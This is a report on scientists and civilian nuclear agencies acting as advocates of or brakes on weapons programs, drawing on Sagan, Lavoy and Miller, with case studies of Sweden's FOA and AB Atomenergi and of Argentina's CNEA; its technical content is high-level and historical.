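# Scientists and Civilian Nuclear Agencies as Advocates of and Brakes on Weapons Programs

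## How a civilian atomic agency comes to hold a weapons option

Many of the scientists and engineers that a nuclear weapons program needs work for civilian employers. The most important of these is usually the atomic energy commission, the state body that runs a country's reactors, fuel plants and nuclear research. Since 1945, these commissions, along with defence laboratories and individual physicists, have sometimes pushed governments towards the bomb and sometimes slowed them down or talked them out of it. In this report, an Advocate is a scientist or agency whose actions made a weapons program more likely, faster or harder to stop, and a Brake is one whose actions made it less likely, slower or easier to stop. Neither definition depends on motive, so an agency that wanted only a bigger reactor budget still counts as an Advocate if the plant it built brought a bomb closer.

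Much of this influence arises before a government has decided whether to build a bomb. A country can hold a weapons option, meaning the ability to build a bomb within a few years, without having decided to build one, and the agency's own staff often maintain this option. People now also ask how far experts can steer their employers at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because these companies also rely on experts who may disagree with them.

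### Fissile material and the two routes to it

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), a design that makes the material explode, and a means of delivery. The material is the hardest to get because producing it takes a set of large, expensive and specialised plants. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), noted that the basic principles of weapon design had been widely known for decades, and that a competent designer could be confident, without a nuclear test, that a simple fission weapon would work. Every state then seeking the bomb already had combat aircraft.

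One route is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the most common power reactors use uranium enriched to 2 to 5 percent, and weapons generally use uranium enriched above 80 percent. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to either level. Many commercial enrichment plants could produce enough uranium for hundreds of weapons a year if their operators reconfigured them.

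The other route uses a reactor, which turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium as it operates. Reprocessing, a chemical separation, then recovers the plutonium from the used fuel. A weapons option requires little plutonium by industrial standards. A reactor with a hundredth of the heat output of a large power station produces about 10 kilograms a year, according to figures from the Office of Technology Assessment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity".

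An agency that plans for nuclear electricity has a civil reason for nearly every step towards weapons material. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) sets out the conventional argument. The agency trains physicists and engineers and builds reactors, and it may want enrichment to make its own fuel and reprocessing to reduce waste and reuse the plutonium. The civil purpose also lets a government buy sensitive equipment abroad and plausibly deny that it wants a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a 1946 American study of international control, had already concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic power required the same industry.

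A civilian agency contributes to a weapons option mainly through its fuel plants and its people, and less through its power stations. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that diverting material from commercial reactors was neither the easiest nor the most efficient way to build a bomb. Plutonium from the reactors' normal operation is usable in weapons but harder to work with, and the office knew of no military program that had relied on it. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nuclear material does not go to weapons, also make diversion from declared plants difficult. However, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could accumulate material under inspection and then withdraw from the treaty.

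### How often the option turns into a program

Most countries with nuclear power never tried to build a bomb. Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, counts twenty-eight states that had a power reactor in operation or under construction and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. The energy program came before the weapons program in only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons program began, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to acquire a bomb.

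Miller's explanation is political. Reactors and foreign purchases give intelligence services something to watch, and a country that imports its fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common reactor type. The managers of a successful power program want to keep access to foreign suppliers, so they can have a selfish reason to act as a Brake.

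There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the trade site CleanTechnica, in *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, quotes another figure from the same article: the yearly probability of starting a weapons program was more than twice as high in countries with an energy program. Miller claims that the difference is not statistically significant, and with so few weapons programs in the data, both statements can be true. Second, Miller dates energy programs from the construction of a power reactor, which reveals rather little about atomic agencies because they can be older than that. His table lists South Africa as having begun its power reactors after its weapons program, yet the early research on explosives took place inside its Atomic Energy Board.

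### Estimates, and who supplies them

A minister who asks what a bomb would cost can get very different honest answers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, producing the nuclear material domestically would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and a full-scale program, especially a secret one without foreign expertise, could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal effort to produce one or two bombs. A country's actual cost and timeline depend on what its plants and staff can already do, and the agency that runs the plants and employs the staff knows this best. Other ministries and foreign intelligence services can produce rival estimates, but they have less information.

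The agency is also an interested party. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, names three kinds of domestic actor that commonly appear in histories of the bomb: the nuclear energy establishment, including state laboratories and civilian reactor officials; units within the armed forces; and politicians whose party or public favours the weapon. Laboratory scientists may favour a weapons project simply because the work is technically exciting and keeps money and prestige coming in. They then look for sponsors among officers with interests of their own, and the resulting coalition can get its way through political power or control of what the government knows.

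### Sagan's three models

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged the near-consensus that states build nuclear weapons because they face military threats. He calls this the security model. In it, a state with a nuclear-armed rival either builds its own bomb or relies on a nuclear ally's promise to protect it, and it gives the bomb up when the threat recedes. Scientists hardly figure in this account, except to carry out the order to build.

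Scientists and civilian nuclear agencies matter a great deal in the domestic politics model. In this model, weapons programs serve the interests of particular groups at home, and foreign threats give those groups openings to press their case. The model can also explain restraint, since a change of government or a stronger opposing coalition may end a program even if the threat abroad stays the same. Sagan adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps such opponents, because its negotiations and reviews create officials whose careers give them an interest in keeping their country in the treaty.

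In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of what a modern state is supposed to have, like a national airline, but norms can also make it illegitimate. Sagan is cautious about how much campaigners can do on their own, because in the political science he draws on, private beliefs gain real influence once powerful states adopt and enforce them.

The first two models lead to very different explanations of the same events in South Africa. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his country had built its six bombs to deter Soviet expansion, and he pointed to the buildup of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975. Sagan's chronology starts earlier, in 1971, when the Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research on the authority of the minister of mines. Its staff tested a scale model, without nuclear material, in May 1974, and the prime minister approved the construction of explosive devices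 later that year. The scientists said afterwards that they had wanted peaceful nuclear explosions, which are declared to be for civil purposes such as excavation but are technically the same as weapons tests. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. These dates are strong evidence against de Klerk's account of how the program began, but weaker evidence about why later governments kept it.

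The security model still has defenders. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares a number of cases and concludes that Sagan's alternatives cannot replace it, because security considerations themselves shape domestic politics and norms. Sagan had already conceded that no theory of domestic politics yet specified when a coalition for the bomb would form or when it would win. Without such a theory, it is hard to show that the people who wanted a weapon influenced the outcome, even though they are easy to identify.

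### Lavoy's mythmakers

Peter Lavoy's work is an attempt to fill in the steps between a threat and a decision. Lavoy (2006), in *Nuclear Proliferation over the Next Decade*, argues that a state is likely to seek nuclear weapons when members of its elite who want them manage to do five things:

1. They emphasise the country's insecurity or its poor international standing.
2. They present nuclear weapons as the best remedy.
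3. They argue that acquiring the weapons is politically, economically and technically feasible.
4. They tie these beliefs to existing cultural norms and political priorities.
5. They convince senior decision-makers to act.

He calls the beliefs "nuclear myths" and the people who spread them mythmakers. A myth in his sense can rest on a real danger. He thinks a weapons program needs an acute security threat to start, but that the threat alone is not enough.

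Scientists have an advantage over generals and party leaders at the third step. Anyone in politics can claim that the bomb would bring safety or influence, but a claim that the country could build one in eighteen months needs an expert's backing. Such a claim can persuade even if it is wrong. Lavoy's main example is Homi Bhabha, head of India's atomic program, whose 1964 cost figures were about a tenth of more realistic ones but still persuaded important politicians.

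Experts can use the same means to spread the belief that a bomb would make the country less secure or less influential. If enough well-placed people come to believe this, the government is unlikely to start or keep funding a weapons program. Doubts about feasibility also weaken support. Lavoy reports that in Venezuela in 2006 President Hugo Chávez often promoted the supposed benefits of nuclear weapons, but that the idea did not spread far because his political, economic and military advisers doubted that the country could develop them.

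Jacques Hymans gives advisers a smaller role. In an article for Smith College, where he taught, he argues that decisions for or against the bomb substantially reflect the psychology of the leaders who make them. His chapter *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* starts from the observation that the costs and benefits of a bomb are immensely hard to calculate, yet leaders have often been quite certain they were right. This is a problem for Lavoy's account because a leader who is already certain needs little persuasion, though he still needs someone to do the work. Almost any country with a nuclear establishment will also contain an enthusiast or two, so finding one after the fact is weak evidence for Lavoy's account unless the leader was undecided beforehand.

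### What scientists can do, and how to tell whether it mattered

Scientists' most common means of persuasion is technical advice. They say what is possible, how long it will take and what it will cost, and their answers can make a project look easy or hopeless. Some also control the work itself. The head of an agency decides which plants to build and which studies to start or stop, often well before a cabinet takes an interest, as the South African board did in 1971. Scientists can also campaign in public, reaching voters and legislators without going through their superiors. They can refuse to take part or resign, though how much this hurts the program depends on whether someone else can do the job. Finally, they can disclose what they know to outsiders such as journalists or a foreign government, as Mordechai Vanunu did with Israel's nuclear program.

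Both Advocates and Brakes can use most of these. Refusal, resignation and disclosure suit Brakes better. Along with critical advice and petitions, they are forms of internal dissent, meaning objection by people who work for or advise the organisation.

Four questions apply to every case:

1. What did the scientists want?
2. Which of the five means did they use?
3. Who made the decision?
4. What would probably have happened without them?

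Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a decision to build or not to build nuclear weapons and work backwards to the threat, or the easing of a threat, that "must" have caused it. Historians of scientists can make the same error when they credit a physicist's objection for a government's restraint, since the government may have held back for some other reason. According to Miller, for instance, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in the 1970s in blocking exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. A scientist in any of those countries could have made an eloquent and correct objection that had no effect on the outcome.

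Sagan considers two explanations for why South Africa dismantled its finished bombs. One is that the Soviet threat was fading, and the other is that white leaders feared who would inherit the arsenal. Neither requires a dissenting scientist. Treating an objection as a cause requires more evidence than the order of events, such as a record from the time that shows the decision-maker citing it, or a delay that began when particular people stopped work and ended when the government replaced them.

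## Sweden: defence researchers, a civilian reactor company and the decision to wait

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, a representative of Sweden's Supreme Commander asked the National Defence Research Institute (FOA) what was known about the atomic bomb. The institute was four months old, and its researchers spent much of the next two decades working out how Sweden could build a bomb. The government never decided to build one, and in August 1968 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

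*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) reconstructs this work from FOA's declassified files. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate paid for the study, by the Swedish historian Thomas Jonter, because it wanted to show the IAEA that the weapons research was over. That is a reason for some care in reading his account of how the research ended. His account of the earlier years is more critical of FOA than a 1987 government inquiry was.

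### How FOA and AB Atomenergi divided the work

The idea of developing a weapons option within a civilian program came from a scientist. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who headed FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden make nuclear energy its main aim and obtain plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, which had produced plutonium for bombs and yielded nuclear energy as a spin-off.

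In February 1948 the chief of the defence staff asked FOA how long a bomb would take to build and what it would cost. FOA replied three months later that a bomb was feasible and would take about eight years, probably longer, and cost 450 million kronor, not counting a build-up period of three to four years. A large reactor producing about a kilogram of plutonium a day would supply five to ten bombs a year. These estimates were based on very little information. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, could say with confidence only that a bomb contained between 10 and 50 kilograms of plutonium. By November 1955, after the United States had released data at a conference in Geneva, he put the amount at 6 kilograms.

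FOA also had a civilian partner, AB Atomenergi, which the government had set up in 1947 to develop nuclear energy. The state owned four-sevenths of the company, and 24 private firms shared the rest. FOA and the company signed an agreement in December 1949, and Jonter describes the division of work in a later report based partly on the company's archive. AB Atomenergi would extract uranium, make fuel, design reactors, obtain heavy water and build a reprocessing plant. Its responsibility ended once it had produced weapons-grade plutonium. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal, design the explosive device and study its effects. In a serious military situation, the company would put its resources at FOA's disposal. Most of FOA's nuclear physicists moved to AB Atomenergi in July 1950, so for a while the two organisations drew on much the same people.

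The company planned to do almost all of its share of the work whether or not Sweden wanted a bomb, since it also hoped to reuse plutonium as reactor fuel. A bomb added one requirement, nearly pure plutonium-239. FOA's 1957 specification allowed no more than 2 percent of the heavier isotope plutonium-240, which builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. The operator therefore has to change the fuel often, preferably without shutting the reactor down, which makes little sense for someone who only wants heat and electricity.

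### Why natural uranium and heavy water kept the option open

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor using it needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor using it can run on unenriched uranium. Very pure graphite also makes this possible, and in 1948 FOA had assumed that a reactor would use it. By 1953 FOA's advisers preferred heavy water because it required less uranium.

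The choice mattered because imported fuel came with conditions. The United States sold enriched uranium from the mid-1950s, but buyers had to promise not to use it for weapons and accept inspections. Sweden had some of the largest uranium deposits in the Western world, including an estimated 300,000 tonnes at Ranstad, though the ore was low-grade. A reactor using Swedish uranium and heavy water free of foreign conditions would produce plutonium that no other government had a right to inspect. Norway was the obvious supplier of heavy water, and Swedish planners worried for years about whether it would sell enough and on what terms.

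None of this proves that the military designed the civilian program. Heavy-water reactors were a common choice in the 1950s, and self-sufficiency appealed to politicians after the Suez crisis threatened oil supplies. Christer Larsson, a journalist at the magazine *Ny Teknik*, argued in 1985 that a small circle had shaped the civilian reactors around a bomb. The government inquiry that followed, led by the defence ministry lawyer Olof Forssberg, concluded instead that the military plans had to adapt to the civilian ones. Jonter mostly agrees with Forssberg on this point.

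His evidence on relations between the two staffs supports that reading. In April 1955 two FOA scientists, Jan Rydberg and Carl-Johan Clemedson, sent AB Atomenergi a twelve-point proposal for closer work on plutonium. The company received it coolly. It did the studies that FOA ordered but, in Jonter's judgement, nothing more. Its employees were mostly engineers who wanted to produce electricity and heating, while their counterparts at FOA wanted to know how a weapon worked. In the mid-1950s neither side knew how far the other had got in separating plutonium, and veterans of both later told Jonter that their own organisation had done it first.

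### The case for a bomb from inside FOA

FOA's scientists made proposals of their own as well as answering the generals' questions. Early in 1953 Rydberg, who ran the nuclear chemistry section, wrote an internal memorandum calling for a new study of Swedish weapons. He argued that lighter bombs for battlefield use had become possible, that even a few would make an attack on Sweden much harder, and that costs were probably falling. Sigvard Eklund, a former FOA physicist who was by then head of research at AB Atomenergi, wrote the study. His role suggests that civilian and military work were barely separate in a country with so few reactor specialists.

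In April 1954 Magnusson told the defence command that Sweden would sooner or later have to consider seriously whether to manufacture atomic bombs. He also asked for more staff and premises for AB Atomenergi and an earlier start for its next reactor. Later that year the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, published a defence plan that made the first official call for Swedish nuclear weapons. Jonter thinks the plan echoes Magnusson's briefing. The briefing may well have strengthened Swedlund's case, but it can hardly have created his interest, because the head of the air force had already called publicly for a Swedish bomb in 1952.

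Magnusson's own study, finished in November 1955, described a weapon of about 100 kilograms that an aircraft, missile or torpedo could carry. It estimated that producing three a year would take an investment of 250 million kronor and 600 to 700 people. He added that most of the money, plant and experience would be useful to the civilian program even if Sweden never built a weapon. Like Lavoy's mythmakers, he was telling politicians that a bomb was feasible, and he was also telling them that they would lose little by preparing for it.

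### Erlander's postponement and the two programs of 1958

He had to persuade Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes Erlander as initially in favour of nuclear weapons. But Swedlund's plan had split his party. When the party board met in February 1956, Erlander proposed putting off the decision, arguing that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed to wait until 1958.

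Erlander's first reason, that the research was incomplete, deserves some suspicion. In a study finished less than three months earlier, Magnusson had concluded that Sweden could build a weapon once it had the plutonium. The research did have real gaps, since AB Atomenergi had so far separated only milligrams of plutonium. But Erlander also needed an argument that both halves of his party could accept, and incomplete research gave him one. Waiting gave opponents time to organise and let supporters continue their technical preparations.

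By July 1958 FOA had two research programs ready for parliament. The device program would deliver 10 kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a finished prototype weapon in 1966 if the government approved it by July 1959. It would take 395 people and about 120 million kronor. The protection program would study an attacker's nuclear weapons so that Sweden could plan its tactics, tanks and fortifications around them. FOA estimated that it would take 283 people and about 100 million kronor. On the government's recommendation, parliament chose the protection program and left open the question of a bomb.

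The two estimates are surprisingly close. The program parliament approved would give FOA more than 70 percent of the staff it had requested for building a bomb.

### What protection research covered

The government's bill excluded research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons, and the protection program ruled out weapons-grade plutonium. FOA considered these limits too narrow, because the government also expected it to keep Sweden ready for a later decision. A Social Democratic committee under Erlander agreed in December 1959 that nobody could draw a sharp line between protection and design, since protecting people from a bomb requires some knowledge of how it works.

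FOA did more than that argument could justify. In September 1959 it asked AB Atomenergi to investigate the technical and economic conditions for producing weapons-grade plutonium. It also requested an extra 5.6 million kronor for design work in the following budget year. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused the money, and a government directive of May 1960 banned research aimed at technical and economic information for making weapons. The company still delivered its reports that spring and summer, including precise figures for a Swedish plutonium factory. FOA also gave the aircraft maker SAAB the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton device for a missile study, and told the head of the army that a 15-centimetre gun could fire a nuclear shell weighing 40 kilograms.

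Larsson thought that a handful of ministers, officers and researchers had deceived parliament, whereas Forssberg found that FOA had always stayed within its instructions. Jonter takes a position between them, which seems the most convincing. He accepts that parliament never banned every preparation for a bomb, so some design work was legitimate. Cost estimates for a plutonium factory are harder to defend, since they don't help in planning protection against nuclear attack. He concludes that FOA overstepped the limits between 1958 and 1962.

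The government probably knew about this. The Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind, had ordered much of the work. Jonter reasons that Andersson must have known about it, given how closely he followed defence planning. Parliament's defence committee had the right to see the secret material, though most members of parliament never looked into it. From the budget year 1962/63, the government's directives no longer included the ban. Jonter suspects that ministers wanted the research to go on but did not dare ask parliament for permission. In his later article he says outright that protection research served in practice as a cover for technical preparations.

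The most detailed plan came in February 1962, when a group working for the Supreme Commander, with close involvement from FOA, costed an arsenal of 100 tactical nuclear weapons (fairly small ones for use against an invading force). Its estimates ranged from 1,115 million kronor, with aircraft to carry the bombs and a reactor built only to produce plutonium, to 1,988 million, with a civilian reactor and a mix of aircraft, missiles and submarines. The program would take about 5 percent of the defence budget from 1965 to 1975. The group recommended acquiring the arsenal in stages and postponing the final decision until the weapons could enter service fairly quickly.

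### Advocate, servant of policy or means of delay

Until 1958, FOA fit the definition of an Advocate fairly well. Rydberg asked for a study that nobody had ordered, Magnusson urged the defence command to speed up the reactors, and both men's work shortened the time needed to build a bomb. Ljunggren's 1945 proposal may have mattered most, because it gave Sweden a way to pursue the weapons option without voting for it.

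After 1958 FOA mainly carried out policy set by others, who disagreed about what they wanted. The Supreme Commander ordered studies for a weapon, the cabinet wanted to be able to say yes or no later, and parliament had approved only work on protection. FOA interpreted its instructions as broadly as it could, but it could not create a program that way. When Andersson refused to fund design work in 1960, FOA could continue only on paper.

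Erlander used the research as a means of delay. As long as FOA had more to find out, he had a respectable reason to wait. There is no sign that the scientists deliberately worked slowly to help him, and their forecasts show how the delay built up.

| Year of forecast | Who made it | When the first weapon could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | FOA | 1956 or later |
| 1955 | FOA | 1963 to 1965, perhaps two years earlier with more effort |
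| 1958 | FOA, in the device program | 1966 |
| 1962 | The Supreme Commander's group | 1972, or a few years sooner with quick access to heavy water |

Over fourteen years of research, the expected date moved back by about sixteen years, so Jonter's claim that Sweden had a latent capability by 1955 seems generous. He uses the criteria of the American political scientist Stephen Meyer, who allowed up to six years for a state that started with no nuclear industry, and the most optimistic Swedish forecast in 1955 was also six years. Jonter replies that Sweden's expertise would have shortened the work if the government had committed all its resources to it. The claim is much safer for 1968, since Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years.

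The group of 1962 blamed the latest delay on the civilian reactor program, which was running late. Ljunggren may not have foreseen that, under his bargain, the bomb could be built no faster than the civilian reactors, and that it would lose its source of plutonium if the reactor builders changed their minds about fuel.

### The reactor program moves away from the bomb

They changed their minds, largely because of price. The United States cut its uranium price sharply at the end of the 1950s, and a Swedish study in 1959 found that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American imports. The private firms' experts were willing to import uranium and accept inspections, but a majority of the advisory body still wanted the mine and plant at Ranstad for self-sufficiency. Ranstad was meant to supply 120 tonnes a year but produced about 213 tonnes in total.

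In 2001 Jonter wrote that Washington had presumably cut the price of enriched fuel to stop bombs from being built, and by 2019 he stated this as fact. When Rydberg raised the suspicion with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Seaborg denied any political motive and asked whether Sweden was planning a weapon. The motive made little difference to the Swedish program, because cheap enriched fuel made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, more attractive to anyone selling electricity, and buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons.

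AB Atomenergi gave up its pilot plant for heavy water in 1961 and later also dropped the reprocessing plant it had planned at Sannäs on the west coast. The reprocessing plant would have been profitable only at a large scale, which meant waiting until the 1970s, and European countries were building a shared plant in Belgium that Sweden could use. A power company therefore had no urgent need for a Swedish plant, although a weapons program required one.

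That left the two reactors. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started in July 1963, heated the suburb of Farsta and closed in 1974. The Supreme Commander's staff had calculated in 1961 that it could yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two bombs, if its operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual. They would first have had to replace 26 tonnes of American heavy water, because using it for weapons would have broken the spirit of Sweden's 1956 agreement with the United States. Jonter writes in his 2019 article that the company built its heavy-water reactors to produce weapons-grade plutonium. His earlier report casts doubt on this for Ågesta, which had no equipment for changing fuel while it was running.

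Marviken, near Norrköping, was the better prospect. It was larger, its first design allowed refuelling during operation, and the 1962 group chose it as the main source of plutonium. Defence planners soon heard that it would probably run on enriched uranium. They discussed switching it back to natural uranium later, but this would have been slow and expensive, and other countries would almost certainly have noticed.

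The engineers wanted enriched fuel for their own reasons. They hoped to superheat the steam, which promised more power from the same reactor, but AB Atomenergi thought this too risky with natural uranium, the fuel parliament had specified. In 1964 the company ordered 40 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium from Britain. It also imported 180 tonnes of heavy water from the United States. The superheating then proved unsafe, partly because it could corrode the fuel, and the repairs would have cost another 40 million kronor. The project ended in May 1970, and the reactor never operated. By then the Swedish manufacturer ASEA had been selling light-water reactors for five years, and in 1966 Sweden had signed an agreement that guaranteed American uranium for thirty years in exchange for a pledge of peaceful use.

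The reactor engineers and their industrial customers therefore acted as brakes on the weapons program. They took away the materials that a bomb needed, mostly while trying to produce cheap and reliable power. This fits Miller's point about power managers and foreign suppliers, and shows that such people can weaken a weapons option without being consulted about it.

### The campaign, the armed services and Washington

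The open opposition to the bomb came from politicians and the public. Inga Thorsson, who led the Federation of Social Democratic Women, told the party board in February 1956 that her organisation would publicly oppose nuclear weapons. She and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström left the meeting in protest. Thorsson then organised local meetings around the country, and her federation became the bomb's strongest opponent.

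Twenty-one authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that grew into a national campaign, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. It recruited across much of the political spectrum but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that opponents could not dismiss it as a Soviet front. Labour unions, churches and temperance societies also publicly opposed the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines carried nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959.

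In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 percent and opposition had risen to 69 percent. Public opinion was still almost evenly divided when Erlander first postponed the decision, so the split in his party better explains that postponement. Opinion shifted during the waiting period, which made it much harder politically for any government to approve the weapons later.

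Meanwhile, the armed services were losing enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force began to fear that its new fighter aircraft would have to compete with the bomb for funds. The Kennedy administration's move away from massive retaliation, the threat to answer an attack with an all-out nuclear strike, also led Swedish planners to rethink what nuclear weapons were for. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research.

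Fuel was not the only source of American influence over Sweden. By 1960 the US government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, and Sweden was coming to depend on American missile technology. A National Security Council document from that year said the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter has found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this. He believes that the military command nevertheless sensed the change and came to think that American nuclear weapons protected Sweden too, which made it easier for the command to give up the idea of a Swedish bomb.

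### How much the scientists explain

Jonter's 2019 article names no Swedish physicist or engineer who objected to the bomb as such, and describes nothing like the Göttingen declaration of 1957, in which leading West German physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons. Some of the academics in the Swedish campaign may have been scientists, but he does not say so. This is weak evidence that Swedish scientists were generally silent, because his research started from the archives of FOA and AB Atomenergi, where a physicist who quietly declined to work for either would have left little trace.

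The closest thing to collective advice from senior scientists came in 1953, when a small secret group reviewed Eklund's study. The notes in *The Development of a Latent Capability to Produce Nuclear Weapons, 1945–59* (Jonter 2016) list among its members the physicists Hannes Alfvén and Torsten Gustafson and the chemist The Svedberg, a Nobel laureate. They accepted Eklund's technical summary but asked what would happen to the rest of society if a weapons program absorbed so many trained researchers. Forssberg's inquiry reports that the conclusion was to postpone the military program for a few years while the nuclear energy work continued as before. The group was therefore a mild Brake, because of a shortage of physicists.

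Jonter gives little weight to dissent by scientists in explaining Sweden's decision. In 2010 he named rising public opposition, the tension between civilian nuclear power and the weapons option, American policy, and stronger international norms against proliferation. In 2019 he repeated the first three and added Erlander, without whose skilful management he found the reversal hard to imagine. Of these causes, scientists and engineers contributed mainly to the tension between civilian power and weapons. They supplied most of Sweden's ability to build a bomb, and their choice of reactors later helped to erode it, but they account for much less of the decision not to build one. Even if FOA's researchers had all favoured a bomb to the end, the split in Erlander's party, public opposition and the American conditions on fuel would still have been obstacles.

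Gustafson is the one scientist who might change this estimate. A professor at Lund and a university friend of Erlander's, he was the prime minister's personal adviser on nuclear matters after the war. Erlander had studied some physics, and he recalled reading scientific papers and talking to Gustafson, Niels Bohr and the British physicist Patrick Blackett. Erlander began to doubt the case for a bomb in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that it would make Sweden more vulnerable. Jonter's article does not cover what Gustafson advised in those years. The two men's letters are in the labour movement's archive in Stockholm, and if they show Gustafson arguing against the bomb before Erlander turned against it, a scientist would deserve more of the credit.

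## Argentina: an atomic energy commission led by naval officers

Argentina put nearly all its nuclear work under one body, the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), whereas Sweden divided its work between a defence institute and a reactor company. Naval officers ran the commission from 1952 until the end of 1983, but its staff, who numbered about 3,000 by 1971, were almost all civilians. Argentina had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1983 the commission revealed a secret plant for enriching uranium. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in power wanted a bomb.

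### Huemul and the scientists who exposed it

President Juan Perón founded CNEA in 1950, mainly to administer the laboratory for a nuclear fusion experiment that did not work. *The rise of the Argentine Nuclear Program* (Rodríguez, 2023) describes how Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, persuaded Perón that he could produce cheap and unlimited energy by fusion, which no country knew how to do. Perón gave him a large laboratory on the island of Huemul, near Bariloche in the south. After about a year Richter claimed success, and Perón announced it to the world's press. Richter then refused to repeat the experiment.

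In September 1952 the government sent a commission to the island. *Una política inteligente* (Pozzo, 2017) lists its members as the physicist José Balseiro, the engineers Mario Báncora and Otto Gamba, a Captain Beninson and the priest Juan Bussolini. The commission traced Richter's results to instrument errors and misinterpretation, and the government closed the project in November.

The investigators' advice had an unusually clear effect. Although Perón had publicly backed Richter, his government gave up the project about two months after their visit. Huemul was an energy project, so the investigators count as neither Advocates nor Brakes, but they helped clear the way for more serious work. A separate directorate that the government had set up in 1951 to train nuclear staff continued after Richter, and Báncora later headed CNEA's reactor division.

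The armed forces were interested in nuclear energy before Perón became president. A 1945 decree banned uranium exports because the ore might one day supply industry with energy. Argentina spent heavily on imported fuel, and many officers regarded factories and power stations as part of national defence. The decree that founded CNEA left the armed forces in charge of it and declared that Argentina had no offensive intentions.

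### Sabato's idea of autonomy and the choice of reactor

Jorge Sabato, who led CNEA's metallurgy work and stayed until 1970, gave the commission its guiding idea, which he called technological autonomy. As Rodríguez explains it, a country should learn by solving practical problems until it can decide for itself what to make and what to import. Sabato wanted Argentina to stop buying finished plants that its own engineers did not understand, and to bring local firms into each project. More than 60 Argentine companies worked on a research reactor that opened in 1967. Local industry supplied about 40 percent of the first power station, Atucha I, and 51 percent of the second, Embalse.

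Natural uranium suited this idea for much the same reasons as in Sweden, since Argentina had its own ore and could learn to make the fuel. Both power stations used it with heavy water, but West Germany and Canada supplied the reactors, and Argentina also had to import the heavy water. In *Argentina. Situación nuclear actual*, a 1978 interview, Castro Madero, then CNEA's president, admitted that the whole nuclear plan was very vulnerable to the attitude of foreign suppliers.

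Foreign analysts noticed that the choice also had military advantages. In 1975 the American political scientist John Redick wrote that Argentina's program bore a disturbing resemblance to India's, and that every step seemed designed to allow a quick move to weapons. CNEA's engineers denied it. Báncora said that India's test had only complicated their lives. Jorge Cosentino, who ran Atucha I, told the *Washington Post* that the reactor produced 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, but that its composition was wrong for a bomb. Such plutonium can still be used in weapons, but Cosentino was right that Argentina had no military program to use it.

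### The expansion under Castro Madero

Carlos Castro Madero took over CNEA immediately after the military coup of March 1976. He was a navy captain, later a vice admiral, with a degree in nuclear physics from the Balseiro Institute in Bariloche. He announced that the nuclear plan would cost 5.5 billion dollars by 1985. He wanted Argentina, which had about 6,000 megawatts of total generating capacity, to have 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. In 1979 the junta approved four more reactors and a complete fuel cycle by 1997. The nuclear budget rose from about 230 million dollars in 1978 to more than a billion a year. *Periferia y fronteras tecnológicas* (Hurtado de Mendoza, 2009) gives the fullest account of Castro Madero's years in office.

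This ran against the junta's own economic policy, which opened the country to imports. Much of local industry collapsed, but CNEA went on promoting local suppliers, as it had since the 1960s. Hurtado de Mendoza attributes this contrast to a "nuclear culture", a set of aims that CNEA's staff shared with industrially minded officers and that outlasted changes of government. He also concedes that a democratic government could hardly have found the consensus needed for spending on this scale.

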